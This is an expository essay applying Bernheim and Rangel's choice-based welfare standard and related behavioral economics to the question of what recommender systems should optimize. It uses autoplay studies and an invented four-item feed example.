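# Welfare standards for inconsistent choosers, applied to what recommender systems optimize

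## Recommender objectives and users who choose inconsistently

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large collection and ranks them for a particular person, usually without a typed query. Social media feeds, music and video services, news apps and online shops all use recommender systems. Behavioral welfare economics studies how to judge what is good for people whose choices conflict, meaning that they choose one option in one setting and the other in another, although the options themselves have not changed. This problem arises for recommender systems because they learn what to show mainly from what people do, and what people do in front of a screen depends on the hour, the layout and whether the next item plays automatically. Someone designing a feed for such users has to decide which of their choices to follow, and economists have proposed several competing standards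 for doing so.

### What a recommender system maximizes

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that most large commercial systems roughly share. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter cuts what remains, sometimes billions of items, down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate using data about the item, the person and the context, such as the time of day, and the highest-scoring items go into the feed. Many systems then reorder the result so that one topic or source does not fill the screen.

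A system's recommender objective is the quantity it is built to maximize when it selects and orders items. The score it gives each item reflects the platform's idea of a good item and usually combines predictions of several responses. *ReAlign* (2026), a paper on the reshuffling step, uses a weighted sum of its estimates for clicks, watch time, likes and shares.

A recommender's objective has to be a number because software can sort items only if each has a score. Training also needs a number, since it adjusts a model's parameters until some quantity rises or falls. So does the A/B test that a company normally runs before launching a change, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares that group's averages with everyone else's. "Show people what is good for them" doesn't give the software a score to sort by. A list of prohibitions does not help much either because, as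 Stray and colleagues point out, a rule against promoting false news doesn't determine which true stories to show.

Platforms mostly optimize for engagement, meaning logged behavior such as clicks, viewing time and session length. Stray and colleagues define it more carefully, as behavior that users produce in normal use of a platform and that designers take to correlate with value to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation can be loose. If older people read more slowly, a system that counts seconds spent on a page will overestimate how much they liked what they read. Real systems also use other signals, such as the credibility of a source, but most rely mainly on some form of engagement.

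### From what people do to what they want

Maximizing engagement for the user's sake makes sense only if people's choices show what they prefer, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions*, spell out the reasoning for YouTube: users want to spend the time they spend watching videos, and what they want is what is best for them, so YouTube should maximize watch time. Companies seldom write this down, but research terminology reflects it. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) uses a table of ratings for every user and item, which platforms typically infer from watch time, views, likes and comments. It calls this table a matrix of revealed preferences, and it calls a platform whose payoff is the sum of the table's entries an "engagement learner". The same ratings are therefore used to represent what users want and to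 measure what the platform can sell to advertisers.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, split the assumption into two premises. The first is that each user has a single utility function, which assigns every option a value for that user. The second is that users always pick the available option with the highest value. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, find the same idea in the field's traditional description of its task as "finding good items", where "good" means relevant to the user who receives them.

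*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) argues that engaging with an item is some evidence of valuing it but is not the same thing. Its examples are people who reply to a post because it made them angry, click on an item to find out what it is, or keep watching something out of temptation. An explicit "like" is better evidence than a click.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform that infers preferences from behavior can serve its users badly even if it isn't pursuing advertising revenue. Their example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who infers preferences from behavior will refill the bowl, and that may be what the guest wants. But the guest may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away, in which case the refill makes the evening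 worse, even though the host is kind and has no interest in selling chips. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill. A record of how much people ate cannot distinguish these cases.

Revealed preference is still a defensible starting point. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who found that personalized rankings gave users substantially more consumer surplus than a single bestseller ranking, though some users gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. Economists usually estimate it from choices, however, so the finding is evidence of a gain only if we accept that choices show what things are worth to people.

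### When choices can stand in for welfare

Standard welfare economics ranks options for a person by what the person chooses, which is coherent when the choices satisfy the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Roughly, the axiom requires that a person who picks *x* from a set that also contains *y* never picks *y* from another set that contains *x*. As Bernheim (2008) explains in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, when the axiom holds, saying that *x* ranks above *y* for this person just means that the person takes *x*, and not *y*, when offered both. The economist can read the ranking off the choices without a theory of how the person thinks.

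Bernheim lists reasons for letting the ranking implied by a person's choices count as that person's welfare. The choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may produce better government than the alternatives, or choice may deserve respect whatever it leads to.

A choice reversal breaks the arrangement. The term comes from Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, who prefer it to the more common "preference reversal" because it describes only what an observer can see. A person picks *x* over *y* under one ancillary condition and *y* over *x* under another, where an ancillary condition is a feature of the choice setting, such as timing, order or a default, that may alter the choice but that the evaluator does not take to matter to the evaluation. Suppose a user takes a short clip over a long article in the evening and the article over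 the clip in the morning. A utility function *u* defined on the items would have to satisfy

*u*(clip) > *u*(article) and *u*(article) > *u*(clip),

and no function does. The reasons for deference do not help here, since each of them speaks for the evening choice and for the morning choice alike until somebody adds a ground for trusting one of them more.

There is an obvious way out, which is to say that a clip in the evening and a clip in the morning are different goods. The contradiction then disappears:

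*u*(clip, evening) > *u*(article, evening) and *u*(article, morning) > *u*(clip, morning).

But Bernheim shows that this repair gives up too much, because it leaves no way to compare settings without further assumptions. The two inequalities compare options within the evening and within the morning, but neither compares an evening outcome with a morning one. If well-being can depend on the setting in any way at all, choices made within each setting never show which setting leaves the person better off. Asking the person to choose between the settings does not solve this by itself, because that choice is a new decision with its own setting. A feed designer wondering whether to switch off autoplay wants to make this comparison between settings.

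### Evidence that settings change choices

*Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) draws on unusually good data about how often people reverse themselves outside the laboratory. The data came from Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers queued films, kept up to three at home for as long as they liked, and returned them in whatever order they finished them. They were choosing for later when they queued a film and for now when they watched one. Over four months, 4,474 customers rented 101,545 discs. The study used volunteers' ratings to place films on a scale from "should" (documentaries, for example) to "want" (action films).

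Customers held "should" films longer. They were also slightly more likely to return two films in reverse order when they had rented the "should" film first. The probability rose by 1.3 percent from a baseline of 12 percent. So people do queue one film and watch another, and momentary temptation explains a modest part of this. Customers held "should" films for less extra time as they gained experience with the service, which is some evidence that they had not been following a sensible plan all along. Anwar and colleagues add that one of them rented the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched after four months, and eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight.

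The interface can also affect what users choose. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) randomly assigned half of 76 fairly heavy Netflix users in the United States to turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. The catalogue stayed the same for everyone. Compared with the group that kept autoplay on, and with their own earlier viewing, those who turned it off watched an average of 21 minutes less per day, and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. The gap between programs grew by about 24 seconds. This is a reversal between "watch another" and "stop", though the experiment establishes it only for the average of a small group, not for any one viewer. The experiment also doesn't show which behavior served people better. Before the study, participants mostly felt in control of their viewing, and they were divided, without having seen the results, over whether autoplay's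 effects outweighed its benefits.

Regulators have started to take a position on that question. In July 2026 the EU accused Facebook and Instagram of addictive design in preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. It told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face fines of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, 2026).

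A platform or regulator that overrides a choice for the chooser's own good risks paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines as interfering with people against their will on the claim that they will be better off or safer for it. The competing principle is consumer sovereignty, which holds that consumers' choices should direct what producers make. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, notes that the term is usually traced to a 1936 book by the economist William Harold Hutt, who cared less about maximizing consumers' welfare than about who holds power in a free society. When a consumer makes conflicting choices, the principle does not determine which one a producer should follow.

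### Four items and three rankings

A small invented example illustrates the difficulty and can be used to test proposals. A user is shown four items: a long article, an update from a friend, a short clip, and a post written to provoke outrage. The user sees them in the evening with autoplay on, in the morning as a plain list of titles, and when queuing items a day ahead.

| Rank | Evening, autoplay on | Morning, list of titles | Queuing a day ahead |
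|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short clip | Friend's update | Long article |
| 2 | Outrage post | Long article | Friend's update |
| 3 | Friend's update | Short clip | Short clip |
| 4 | Long article | Outrage post | Outrage post |

Each column is consistent on its own, so an economist who saw only one could easily write down a utility function that fits it. Across the columns, five of the six pairs reverse, and only the clip and the outrage post keep the same order throughout.

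Pooling the data does not determine which ranking the feed should serve. Suppose a system ranks each pair of items by which one the user chose more often. It produces the morning ranking if the three settings supply equal numbers of choices, but the evening ranking if evenings supply more than half. The result depends on how much of the log comes from each setting, which the platform influences. If autoplay lengthens evening sessions, as it lengthened sessions on Netflix, leaving it on also adds to the evidence for the evening ranking.

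A more capable system could predict clicks better by using the time of day and the layout as inputs, learning all three rankings, and serving each in its own setting. But suppose the user was queuing items for the following evening. Then the first and last columns rank the same four items for the same hour, one in advance and one when that hour arrives. Predicting the later choice more accurately doesn't show that the system should follow it rather than the earlier one.

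### What a designer needs from a standard

*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) describes three steps engineers take to make a feed respect some value: they name the outcome they care about, turn it into a metric, and use the metric to change what the system recommends. Operationalizing a standard means taking the second step. A proposal from welfare economics can be attractive as philosophy and still fail at any of the three steps, so each proposal is worth checking against all of them.

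1. Can a platform compute it? The standard has to yield a number from data that the platform holds or could reasonably collect, whether from logs, from settings that users control or from surveys.
2. Does it rank the options the designer has? Those options are different orderings of the four items, and also different settings, such as autoplay on or off. A standard can be computable and still leave most of them unranked.
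3. Can engineers train or test a ranking system on it? Training takes a value for each of a very large number of individual recommendations. An A/B test needs only an average for each group of users, so a slow or expensive measure may be good enough for testing a feed when it is useless for training one.

Engagement does well on all of these. The logs already exist, every ordering and setting gets a figure, and the same figure works for training and for A/B tests, which largely explains why platforms use it. In the four-item example, it also gives the highest score to whichever setting produces the most clicks and minutes, whether the user is eating chips or salad.

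## Bernheim and Rangel's choice-based standard applied to a feed

Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to judge welfare from choices alone, even when the choices conflict. The evaluator follows a person's choices where they agree across settings and leaves the options unranked where they don't. A feed designer who adopts this standard doesn't have to decide whether users' evening choices or their morning choices show what they want, but the standard may rank very few options.

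### Choice situations and unambiguous choice

The standard starts from a generalized choice situation, G = (X, d), which pairs a set of options X with an ancillary condition d. X contains the options available to the person, according to the information they have. Picking from all four items in the evening with autoplay on is one choice situation. Showing the same items as a list of titles in the morning changes only d, while removing the outrage post from the evening feed changes only X.

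A choice correspondence, C, records behavior. For each situation, C(X, d) is the set of options that the person is willing to choose from X under d. In the four-item example it always holds a single item:

C({article, update, clip, outrage post}, evening) = {clip}.

Bernheim and Rangel assume almost nothing else about behavior, so C can describe careful deliberation, habit or reflex. They do require that the person always chooses something, so the options must include "close the app" if the user can do it. They also require every finite set of options to occur under at least one condition.

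The evaluator has to say which situations count, and these form the welfare-relevant domain. Leaving any of them out takes a separate justification, so for now all of them count. The central definition is then:

x P∗ y if the person never chooses y in any situation that counts and offers both x and y.

Option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is also available. The person need not choose x every time, since they may choose a third option instead. An option is a weak welfare optimum in a set X when no other option in X is unambiguously chosen over it.

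### Which features of a feed are ancillary

Much depends on what goes into d, because counting the hour and the layout as part of the item would again make evening clips and morning clips different goods. Bernheim and Rangel suggest drawing the line by imagining that somebody else decides for the person. A planner who must give someone a red or a green car can sensibly ask which the person would pick, because red means the same thing whoever chooses. Color is therefore a feature of the car. A condition that concerns the act of choosing is ancillary, because it changes when someone else performs the act.

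The test suits recommender systems well because a recommender selects things on the user's behalf. It separates autoplay into two parts, the default and the pause between programs. The countdown makes "keep watching" the default, so the user must act to stop. If the recommender decided that the user would watch two episodes, there would be no need for a countdown, so the default is ancillary. But autoplay also shortens the pause, which the viewer experiences no matter who made the decision. Strictly speaking, two episodes with a break are a different item from two episodes without one. The Netflix experiment changed the default and the pause together, so a clean comparison would have to hold the pause fixed and vary only whether the viewer must press a button.

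Rank position is an easier case. It is an ancillary condition because an article reads the same whether the user found it in the first slot or the ninth, and a delegate who picked the article directly would have no use for slots. In most feeds, however, the recommender picks the order and the user picks the item, so the delegate is choosing the ancillary condition d itself.

"Time of day" covers both the hour when a person watches something and the hour when they choose it. The hour of watching is part of the experience being chosen. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger this way: an option describes what the person would eat in each state of hunger. Tiredness at eleven at night seems similar, so a user who wants a clip when tired and an article when fresh has not reversed a preference. The hour of choosing, however, is an ancillary condition. Suppose a person queues an article for the next evening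 but picks a clip when evening comes. Some would trust the earlier choice because it was made away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Choices alone can't settle that dispute, so Bernheim and Rangel count both.

Under a strict application of the test, the evening and day-ahead columns of the four-item example conflict if the user was queuing for the next evening. The morning column concerns morning viewing, so a strict evaluator would treat it as a ranking of different goods. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line in different places, and their framework works wherever they draw it. For these four items, the answer is the same with or without the morning column.

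The delegate could imitate the user's timing, choosing the clip when it decides in the evening and the article when it decides a day ahead. But Bernheim, in his 2008 lecture, finds it peculiar for a policy to depend on when the planner happens to choose, particularly since the person affected may not know when that was. Under this rule, a platform would serve articles if it computed tomorrow evening's feed overnight and clips if it computed the feed that evening, although users could not tell when it had done so.

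The test can fail when being responsible for a choice is part of the experience. Bernheim describes someone who splits a prize equally with a partner only to avoid guilt, and who might be happier if a third party imposed an unequal split. Likewise, a user who picks the article out of guilt might enjoy a clip that appeared without being chosen. The user's choices would then mislead the delegate, and further choices couldn't reveal the problem because guilt would affect them too. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this difficulty by taking guidance from the choices themselves and not trying to infer feelings.

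### What P∗ guarantees

A welfare ranking can't identify the best option if it goes in circles, and P∗ never does. Suppose that a P∗ b, b P∗ c and c P∗ a, and that the person is offered all three. The person can't choose b, because a is available, or c, because b is available, or a, because c is available. But the person always chooses something, so the circle is impossible. The same argument works for a circle of any length. Every finite set of options therefore contains at least one weak welfare optimum, however erratic the person's choices are.

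But P∗ need not be transitive. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and a from {a, b, c}. Here a P∗ b and b P∗ c, but a and c are unranked because each is sometimes chosen over the other. The proof depends on including the choice from {a, b, c}, because the three pairwise choices alone would form a cycle with no optimum.

The standard also guarantees that whatever a person chooses in a situation that counts is a weak welfare optimum among the options available there. If the person chooses x, no other available option y can be unambiguously chosen over x, because that would require the person never to choose x when y is available. Bernheim and Rangel call this a libertarian principle. In a feed, it means that if a user clicks on an item they could see in a setting that counts, the click was not a mistake.

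The converse fails, so an option can be an optimum in a set from which the person never picks it. Bernheim and Rangel adapt an experiment on jam to show why this is reasonable. A shopper takes strawberry whenever there is only one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Taking nothing may be best, because the shopper chose it from the full shelf, but strawberry may also be best, because the shopper picks it in every comparison simple enough to think about. A user who picks long articles from short lists but closes the app when faced with an endless feed is in a similar position.

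Many other relations also never overrule a choice, including one that ranks nothing, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that P∗ is the most discerning. Any relation that never overrules a choice can rank only pairs that P∗ already ranks. To see why, suppose that another relation, Q, ranks x above y where P∗ does not. Then in some situation that counts, the person chose y when x was available. Q implies that the person could have done better, so it overrules that choice.

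Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, shows that P∗ is the only welfare relation that meets three requirements: it contains no cycles, it ranks x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and it never implies that a choice that counts was a mistake. The result depends mostly on the last requirement, which Bernheim defends on procedural grounds. The evaluator should already have removed every identifiable mistake when deciding which choices count, so finding more mistakes afterwards would be inconsistent.

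P∗ also has a simple interpretation in tidy cases. Suppose that every set of options can occur under every condition, and that under each condition d the person's choices maximize some utility function u_d. Then

x P∗ y exactly when u_d(x) > u_d(y) for every d.

The relation x P∗ y holds only when the person ranks x above y under every condition, so that they never choose y when x is available. If they rank y at least as high as x under even one condition, they are willing to choose y from the pair {x, y} under that condition, and P∗ no longer holds. Economists call this unanimity across conditions multi-self Pareto dominance, but Bernheim and Rangel derive it without assuming that a person has several selves.

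Real interfaces often violate the requirement that every set of options can occur under every condition. Autoplay typically offers one next video and the option to stop, whereas a home screen shows dozens of thumbnails. The definition of P∗ still applies, but the evaluator can no longer replace it with checking whether the rankings from different conditions agree.

### The four items under P∗

The four-item example can be kept simple if we assume the user might face any subset of the items in any of the three settings. There are six pairs to check.

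| Pair | Evening, autoplay on | Morning, list of titles | Queuing a day ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article, friend's update | Update | Update | Article | Unranked |
| Article, clip | Clip | Article | Article | Unranked |
| Article, outrage post | Outrage post | Article | Article | Unranked |
| Friend's update, clip | Clip | Update | Update | Unranked |
| Friend's update, outrage post | Outrage post | Update | Update | Unranked |
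| Clip, outrage post | Clip | Clip | Clip | Clip P∗ outrage post |

Every ranking places the clip above the outrage post, but the rankings disagree about the other five pairs. The article, the friend's update and the clip are therefore all weak welfare optima. Removing the morning ranking doesn't change this result, because the evening and day-ahead rankings disagree about the same five pairs.

Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and the clip comes before the outrage post in 12 of them. If the designer's only rule is to put unambiguously better items higher, the standard rules out the other 12 orders and does not rank the ones that remain. The evening order (clip, outrage post, update, article) is one of those that remain, so a designer who ranked purely by evening engagement could satisfy the standard without changing anything.

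The standard gives even less help with layout. Suppose a user chooses x from a fixed set of options with autoplay on, and y from the same set with autoplay off. If x and y are the same, the user gets the same thing either way. If they differ, the user chose x with y available and y with x available, so neither x P∗ y nor y P∗ x holds. When choices under both settings count, no change in ancillary conditions alone can make a person unambiguously better or worse off. Bernheim and Rangel state the same result in terms of money. The result covers most of what an interface designer controls, including autoplay, the order of a fixed list, the size of thumbnails and the placement of the stop button.

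The standard can rank outcomes when the available options change. Suppose an evening feed offers the outrage post, the update and the article, and the user picks the outrage post. When the clip is added, the user picks it instead, which is an improvement under P∗. A new feed can improve on the old choice only if it contains something the old feed lacked, because the old choice was already an optimum among the old options. By the same reasoning, a new feed can do unambiguous harm only by removing something. So the standard applies much more to which items the feed shows than to how it presents them.

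A partial ranking can still be useful if it covers the options that matter to the decision. Bernheim imagines someone who always chooses an apple over any other fruit, always leaves the orange, and wavers between pears and bananas. Replacing this person's orange with any other fruit is an improvement, and the ambiguity about pears and bananas doesn't matter if apples are available. Similarly, if a feed user put the friend's update first in every setting, it would belong in the top slot. In the example, the user's choices conflict about the top slot and agree only about a pair of items lower down.

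An engineer could train a system on the one pair that P∗ ranks by penalizing it for placing an outrage post above a clip. Some other objective would have to order the remaining five pairs. By this standard, an A/B test of autoplay would not show whether autoplay is better or worse for users.

### Computing P∗ from a platform's logs

The four-item user is a harsh, invented example. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, computed how much P∗ ranks in two sets of real people's choices.

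One came from a laboratory experiment by Manzini and Mariotti, in which 102 students chose among plans for receiving €48 in installments. The plans came in two groups of four, and each student made 22 choices, one from every subset of two or more plans in each group. Just over half the students chose inconsistently. For those students, P∗ ranked 80 percent of the pairs on average and left about 1.3 optimal plans in each set of two to four.

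The other data set covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 single-person households. Every household made some inconsistent choices, yet P∗ ranked 99.2 percent of basket pairs on average and again left about 1.3 optima per set.

Those figures are much better than one pair in six, but the grocery result makes the standard look better than it would on a feed. The study counts 7,140 pairs per household, the number of pairs among 120 monthly baskets over ten years, so each basket represents a single decision. Two baskets conflict only if the household bought each when it could have afforded the other, and it had one chance to do so in each direction. Feed users make far more choices, many of them between similar items. The platform also keeps changing the conditions under which they choose, while nobody varied the layout for the students.

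In the grocery data, P∗ had cycles for 19 percent of households, a problem that the students' data could not have revealed. The theorem that P∗ has no cycles assumes that the evaluator knows what the person would choose from every set, but shoppers face only the budgets and prices they happen to face. Bouacida and Martin also had to amend the definition. If a person has never chosen either of two items when the other was available, the original wording makes each unambiguously chosen over the other, because "never" is trivially true both ways. Their version requires x to have been chosen at least once when y was available.

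A feed's logs have far larger gaps. A person choosing among n items can face 2ⁿ − n − 1 different sets of two or more, which is 11 sets for four items and 1,048,555 for twenty, before multiplying by the number of layouts. In a large catalogue, a user can't see even most of the pairs. A million items make about 500 billion pairs. A user who looks at 20 screens of ten items every day sees at most 900 pairs a day on the same screen, or about 330,000 a year, which is less than one pair in a million.

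The platform therefore has to predict most of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this, since C can come from a reliable model of behavior as well as from direct observation. But platforms' models predict probabilities. A typical click model gives every item a nonzero chance of a click, so there is no item the user would never choose, and P∗ ranks nothing. The designer can fix this by treating any probability below some threshold as zero. A high threshold would make the ranking almost complete and a low one would leave it almost empty, but the theory gives no basis for choosing the threshold.

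Observed choices have a related problem, because a single accidental tap can remove a ranking. Suppose a user would always deliberately pick the clip over the outrage post, but accidentally taps the outrage post one time in a hundred when both are on the screen. The chance that the log still shows clip P∗ outrage post is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, after 100 appearances, and about 5 percent after 300. Most statistical methods become more precise as data accumulate, but P∗ loses rankings, because once the log has ranked a pair, further observations can only remove the ranking.

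As a fix, Bernheim and Rangel consider a rule that ignores rare choices, but they see two difficulties with it. There are competing ways to count frequency, and people may choose best in a rare setting. If users of a platform open the plain list once a month and the autoplay feed every night, the rule could discard the choices they make from the list.

The designer must also define X, because the user never sees most of the candidates the system scores. If X includes every candidate, a click on the outrage post counts as choosing it over hundreds of articles the user did not know about, and P∗ loses rankings for no good reason. Bernheim and Rangel's definition points to a smaller set, since it depends on the information available to the user, but the designer must still decide whether X includes items a swipe further down or items the user could have found by searching. A narrower definition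 creates fewer false conflicts but leaves more pairs without evidence.

Stopping, which is always available to the user, is also hard to represent, because stopping after two hours is a different option from stopping after two minutes. A user who watches a clip one night and closes the app on the same clip another night may just have seen enough, which isn't inconsistent. If the analysis treats stopping as a single option, though, every popular item ends up unranked against it. To represent these choices properly, the options would have to be entire sessions rather than single items. The theory permits this, but a platform will almost never observe the same two sessions on offer twice.

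### The coarseness objection

Critics have long suspected that P∗ would rank too few options to be useful. Bouacida and Martin attribute this criticism to Rubinstein and Salant and to Manzini and Mariotti, and ran their study partly to test it. Bernheim and Rangel, who proposed P∗, concede that the relation may be "extremely coarse" when conflicts are severe enough. They add that a theory covering every conceivable choice situation might contain so many inconsistencies that choice would be essentially useless as a guide.

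Bernheim and Rangel's main reply is that the standard's coarseness is proportional to the inconsistency in a person's choices. Suppose a person's behavior converges to maximizing one continuous utility function u, meaning that every choice in every situation eventually falls within any given distance of a best available option. Then the options that P∗ ranks above a given x converge to those with higher u, and the weak welfare optima converge to the options that maximize u. An economist who adopts the standard before anyone has measured the anomalies will therefore get nearly the conventional answer if the anomalies turn out to be small.

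A simplified version of Bernheim and Rangel's model of anchoring (the tendency of an irrelevant number to sway a valuation) shows how this works for autoplay. Let an item's pull on the user be

s + d·t,

where s is its pull without autoplay, t is its sensitivity to autoplay, and d is the strength of autoplay, anywhere from 0 to D. The user picks the item with the greatest pull. Because pull is linear in d, x P∗ y whenever x wins both at d = 0 and at d = D. Let the article have s = 5 and t = 0, and the clip s = 3 and t = 1. If D is 1, the clip's pull never exceeds 4 and the article is unambiguously chosen over it. If D is 3, the clip's pull can reach 6 and the pair is unranked. As D shrinks toward zero, P∗ ranks more pairs, until it ranks every pair with different values of s.

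This is a good reply to the charge that the standard is inherently vague, but it helps less with feeds, for two reasons. First, the result concerns small inconsistencies, and the main difficulty with feeds is that layouts may have large effects. Second, "small" refers to how far a choice falls from the best option, not how often it happens. An accidental tap on the worst item on the screen is a large departure even if it happens once a year. Making such taps rarer doesn't bring P∗ closer to the conventional ranking until they stop altogether.

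Bernheim also defends the ambiguity itself. He argues that if the standard fails to rank two options, that reflects the limits of what we know, and admitting this is more honest than hiding it behind an assumption about true preferences. He adds that ambiguity about choices sometimes makes little difference to the decision at hand, as in his study with Fradkin and Popov of 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Workers tend to keep the default contribution rate their employer sets, as though changing it were extremely costly. Economists disagree about whether to take that cost at face value or attribute it to something like procrastination. But the welfare calculation subtracts the cost only for workers who do change the rate, and their apparent costs are low, so counting the cost in full or discounting it heavily leads to similar conclusions.

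Autoplay probably doesn't work the same way. In the retirement study, the disputed cost falls on the people who leave the default. With autoplay, the dispute is about the value of the extra viewing done by people who stay with the default, and they are likely to be the majority.

### Choices that are consistent and bad

Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, make the opposite objection to P∗, that it ranks options it shouldn't. Because P∗ never contradicts a person's choices, it ranks whatever they consistently choose as better for them, even if it consistently makes them worse off.

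Their example is a person deciding whether to drink. Alcohol is worth 1 and abstaining 0, while being sober is worth 0 and being drunk −2. Drinking leads to drunkenness, so drinking gives a total of −1 and abstaining gives 0. But this person treats the state as fixed when choosing. A drink adds 1 whether the person is sober or drunk, so the person always drinks and always ends up at −1. The person's choices never reverse, and P∗ ranks drinking above abstaining. A familiar worry about feeds has the same structure, with another half hour of clips in place of the drink and the restless mood that follows in place of drunkenness.

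The disagreement is about what counts as an ancillary condition. Dalton and Ghosal hold that psychological states matter to welfare, so an evaluator should compare each action together with the state it produces. Bernheim and Rangel could treat a mood this way, as they do hunger. But their standard would still rank the drink higher, because the drinker chooses it every time. To exclude that choice, Bernheim and Rangel would have to show that the drinker misunderstood the consequences, which takes evidence from outside the choices themselves.

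Bernheim argues that consistent choices deserve trust without such evidence. If someone always takes A over B, and nobody can induce them to take B without misleading, confusing or coercing them, there is a strong presumption that A is better for them. He grants that counterexamples are easy to invent and that the presumption rests largely on introspection. The presumption is reasonable for fruit, but weaker for a product whose makers test thousands of variations to see which one keeps people watching.

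Dalton and Ghosal do find one way to detect, from choices alone, that someone has acted against their own interest. A person chooses between a restaurant where nobody may smoke and one where everybody must, and then chooses whether to smoke in a restaurant that allows either. In their model, someone who picks the smoke-free restaurant but smokes where both are allowed has acted against their own interest in one of the two cases. A platform could run the same comparison by offering a version of its app without clips. If users chose that version but watched clips whenever they were available, P∗ would no longer rank watching clips above not watching them, but would leave the two unranked.

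The platform decides whether anyone can make that comparison. If it removed the queue and the morning list and kept only the evening feed with autoplay, the conflicts in the four-item example would disappear from the log. P∗ computed from what remained would rank all six pairs in the evening order, with the clip as the only optimum. In principle the evaluator should still count the missing situations and predict what the user would do in them, but the platform would no longer collect the data needed to do so.

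## Deciding which of a user's choices count

When every choice in the four-item example counts, P∗ ranks only one of the six pairs. Bernheim and Rangel let the evaluator exclude some choices from the welfare-relevant domain. Doing so can add rankings to P∗ but never removes any, because fewer choices remain in which the person could have picked the lower-ranked option.

| Choices that count | Pairs ranked, out of six | Weak welfare optima |
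|---|---|---|
| All three settings | 1 | Article, friend's update, clip |
| Morning and day ahead | 5 | Article, friend's update |
| Evening with autoplay only | 6 | Clip |
| Morning only | 6 | Friend's update |
| Day ahead only | 6 | Article |

Dropping the autoplay choices would help a designer a great deal, because the morning and day-ahead rankings disagree only about whether the article or the friend's update comes first, so P∗ would rule out 22 of the 24 possible orders. But keeping only the autoplay choices gives a complete ranking, with the clip first and the article last, which is what maximizing evening engagement would have produced. An evaluator can therefore make the article, the friend's update or the clip rank first by choosing which one column to keep. The outrage post can never rank first, because the user chooses the clip over it in every setting.

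Conclusions about users' welfare therefore depend mostly on the reasons for leaving choices out. Bernheim and Rangel want anyone who excludes choices to say so openly and, where possible, to justify it by objective criteria. Exclusion also weakens the protection P∗ gives users, because the guarantee that it never overrules a choice covers only the choices that count. Once the autoplay choices are excluded, an evaluator may call an evening click a mistake.

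### Misperceived options

Bernheim and Rangel's main reason for excluding a choice is that the person was wrong about which options were available. If the options were X but the person believed they were Y and chose accordingly, an evaluator could in principle treat the choice as one from Y. Bernheim and Rangel suspect that we seldom understand a person's thinking well enough to do that, so they exclude the choice instead.

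They trace such errors to faulty attention, memory and forecasting, and to slow learning, all of which can affect people using a feed. A user may tap a thumbnail that misrepresents the video, or forget that the last "quick look" took an hour.

Showing that someone misunderstood their options takes evidence from outside the choices. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who picks x when hearing the options described and y when part of the description is in writing. Nothing in the two choices shows which to trust. If we then learn that the room was dark, or that the person is blind, we trust the choice of x. Simpler evidence that a platform could collect can also be enough, such as the person saying they overlooked something, or a short test showing that they did not know a crucial fact.

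Bernheim and Rangel's most developed case is drug addiction. They argue from neuroscience that repeated use of an addictive substance damages the brain's system for learning which cues predict rewards. In their view, choices made near those cues rest on bad forecasts, so policy should follow choices made elsewhere, such as commitments made in advance. Bernheim warns in his 2016 paper that this evidence is specific to substance addiction and does not discredit impulsive choices in general. To exclude choices prompted by notifications or autoplay on this ground, a designer would need evidence that these features distort users' forecasts, not just that people watch more than they planned.

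When hard evidence is missing, Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a situation as provisionally suspect and computing the result both with and without the choices made in it. In the four-item example, the clip ranks above the outrage post either way, so a designer can act on that ranking without settling the argument about autoplay. The article ranks above the clip only if the designer excludes the autoplay choices, so anyone who disagrees with that ranking can dispute the exclusion.

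The approach gives little guidance when nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as may be true of young children. Bernheim and Rangel would then use the choices of otherwise similar people whose decisions are sound. The maker of a children's video app would struggle to find such people.

### Anomalies in a coherent pattern

Bernheim and Rangel's other main ground for ignoring a choice is coherence. If most of a person's behavior fits a pattern, the evaluator might ignore the few choices that don't. This could deal with accidental taps, but it can't settle the main conflict in the example. Any behavior is coherent if we look at a small enough part of it, such as one column of the example. Bernheim and Rangel admit that they have no general test for when the part is too small.

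Coherence has a natural meaning in one case, where a person can either settle a whole plan in a single binding decision or decide one step at a time. The single decision expresses one point of view, while stepwise decisions mix the views the person holds at different moments. One proposal is to count the single decisions and exclude the stepwise ones. Watching a feed is usually stepwise, because the user decides after each clip whether to watch another, but choosing a playlist can settle the whole evening at once.

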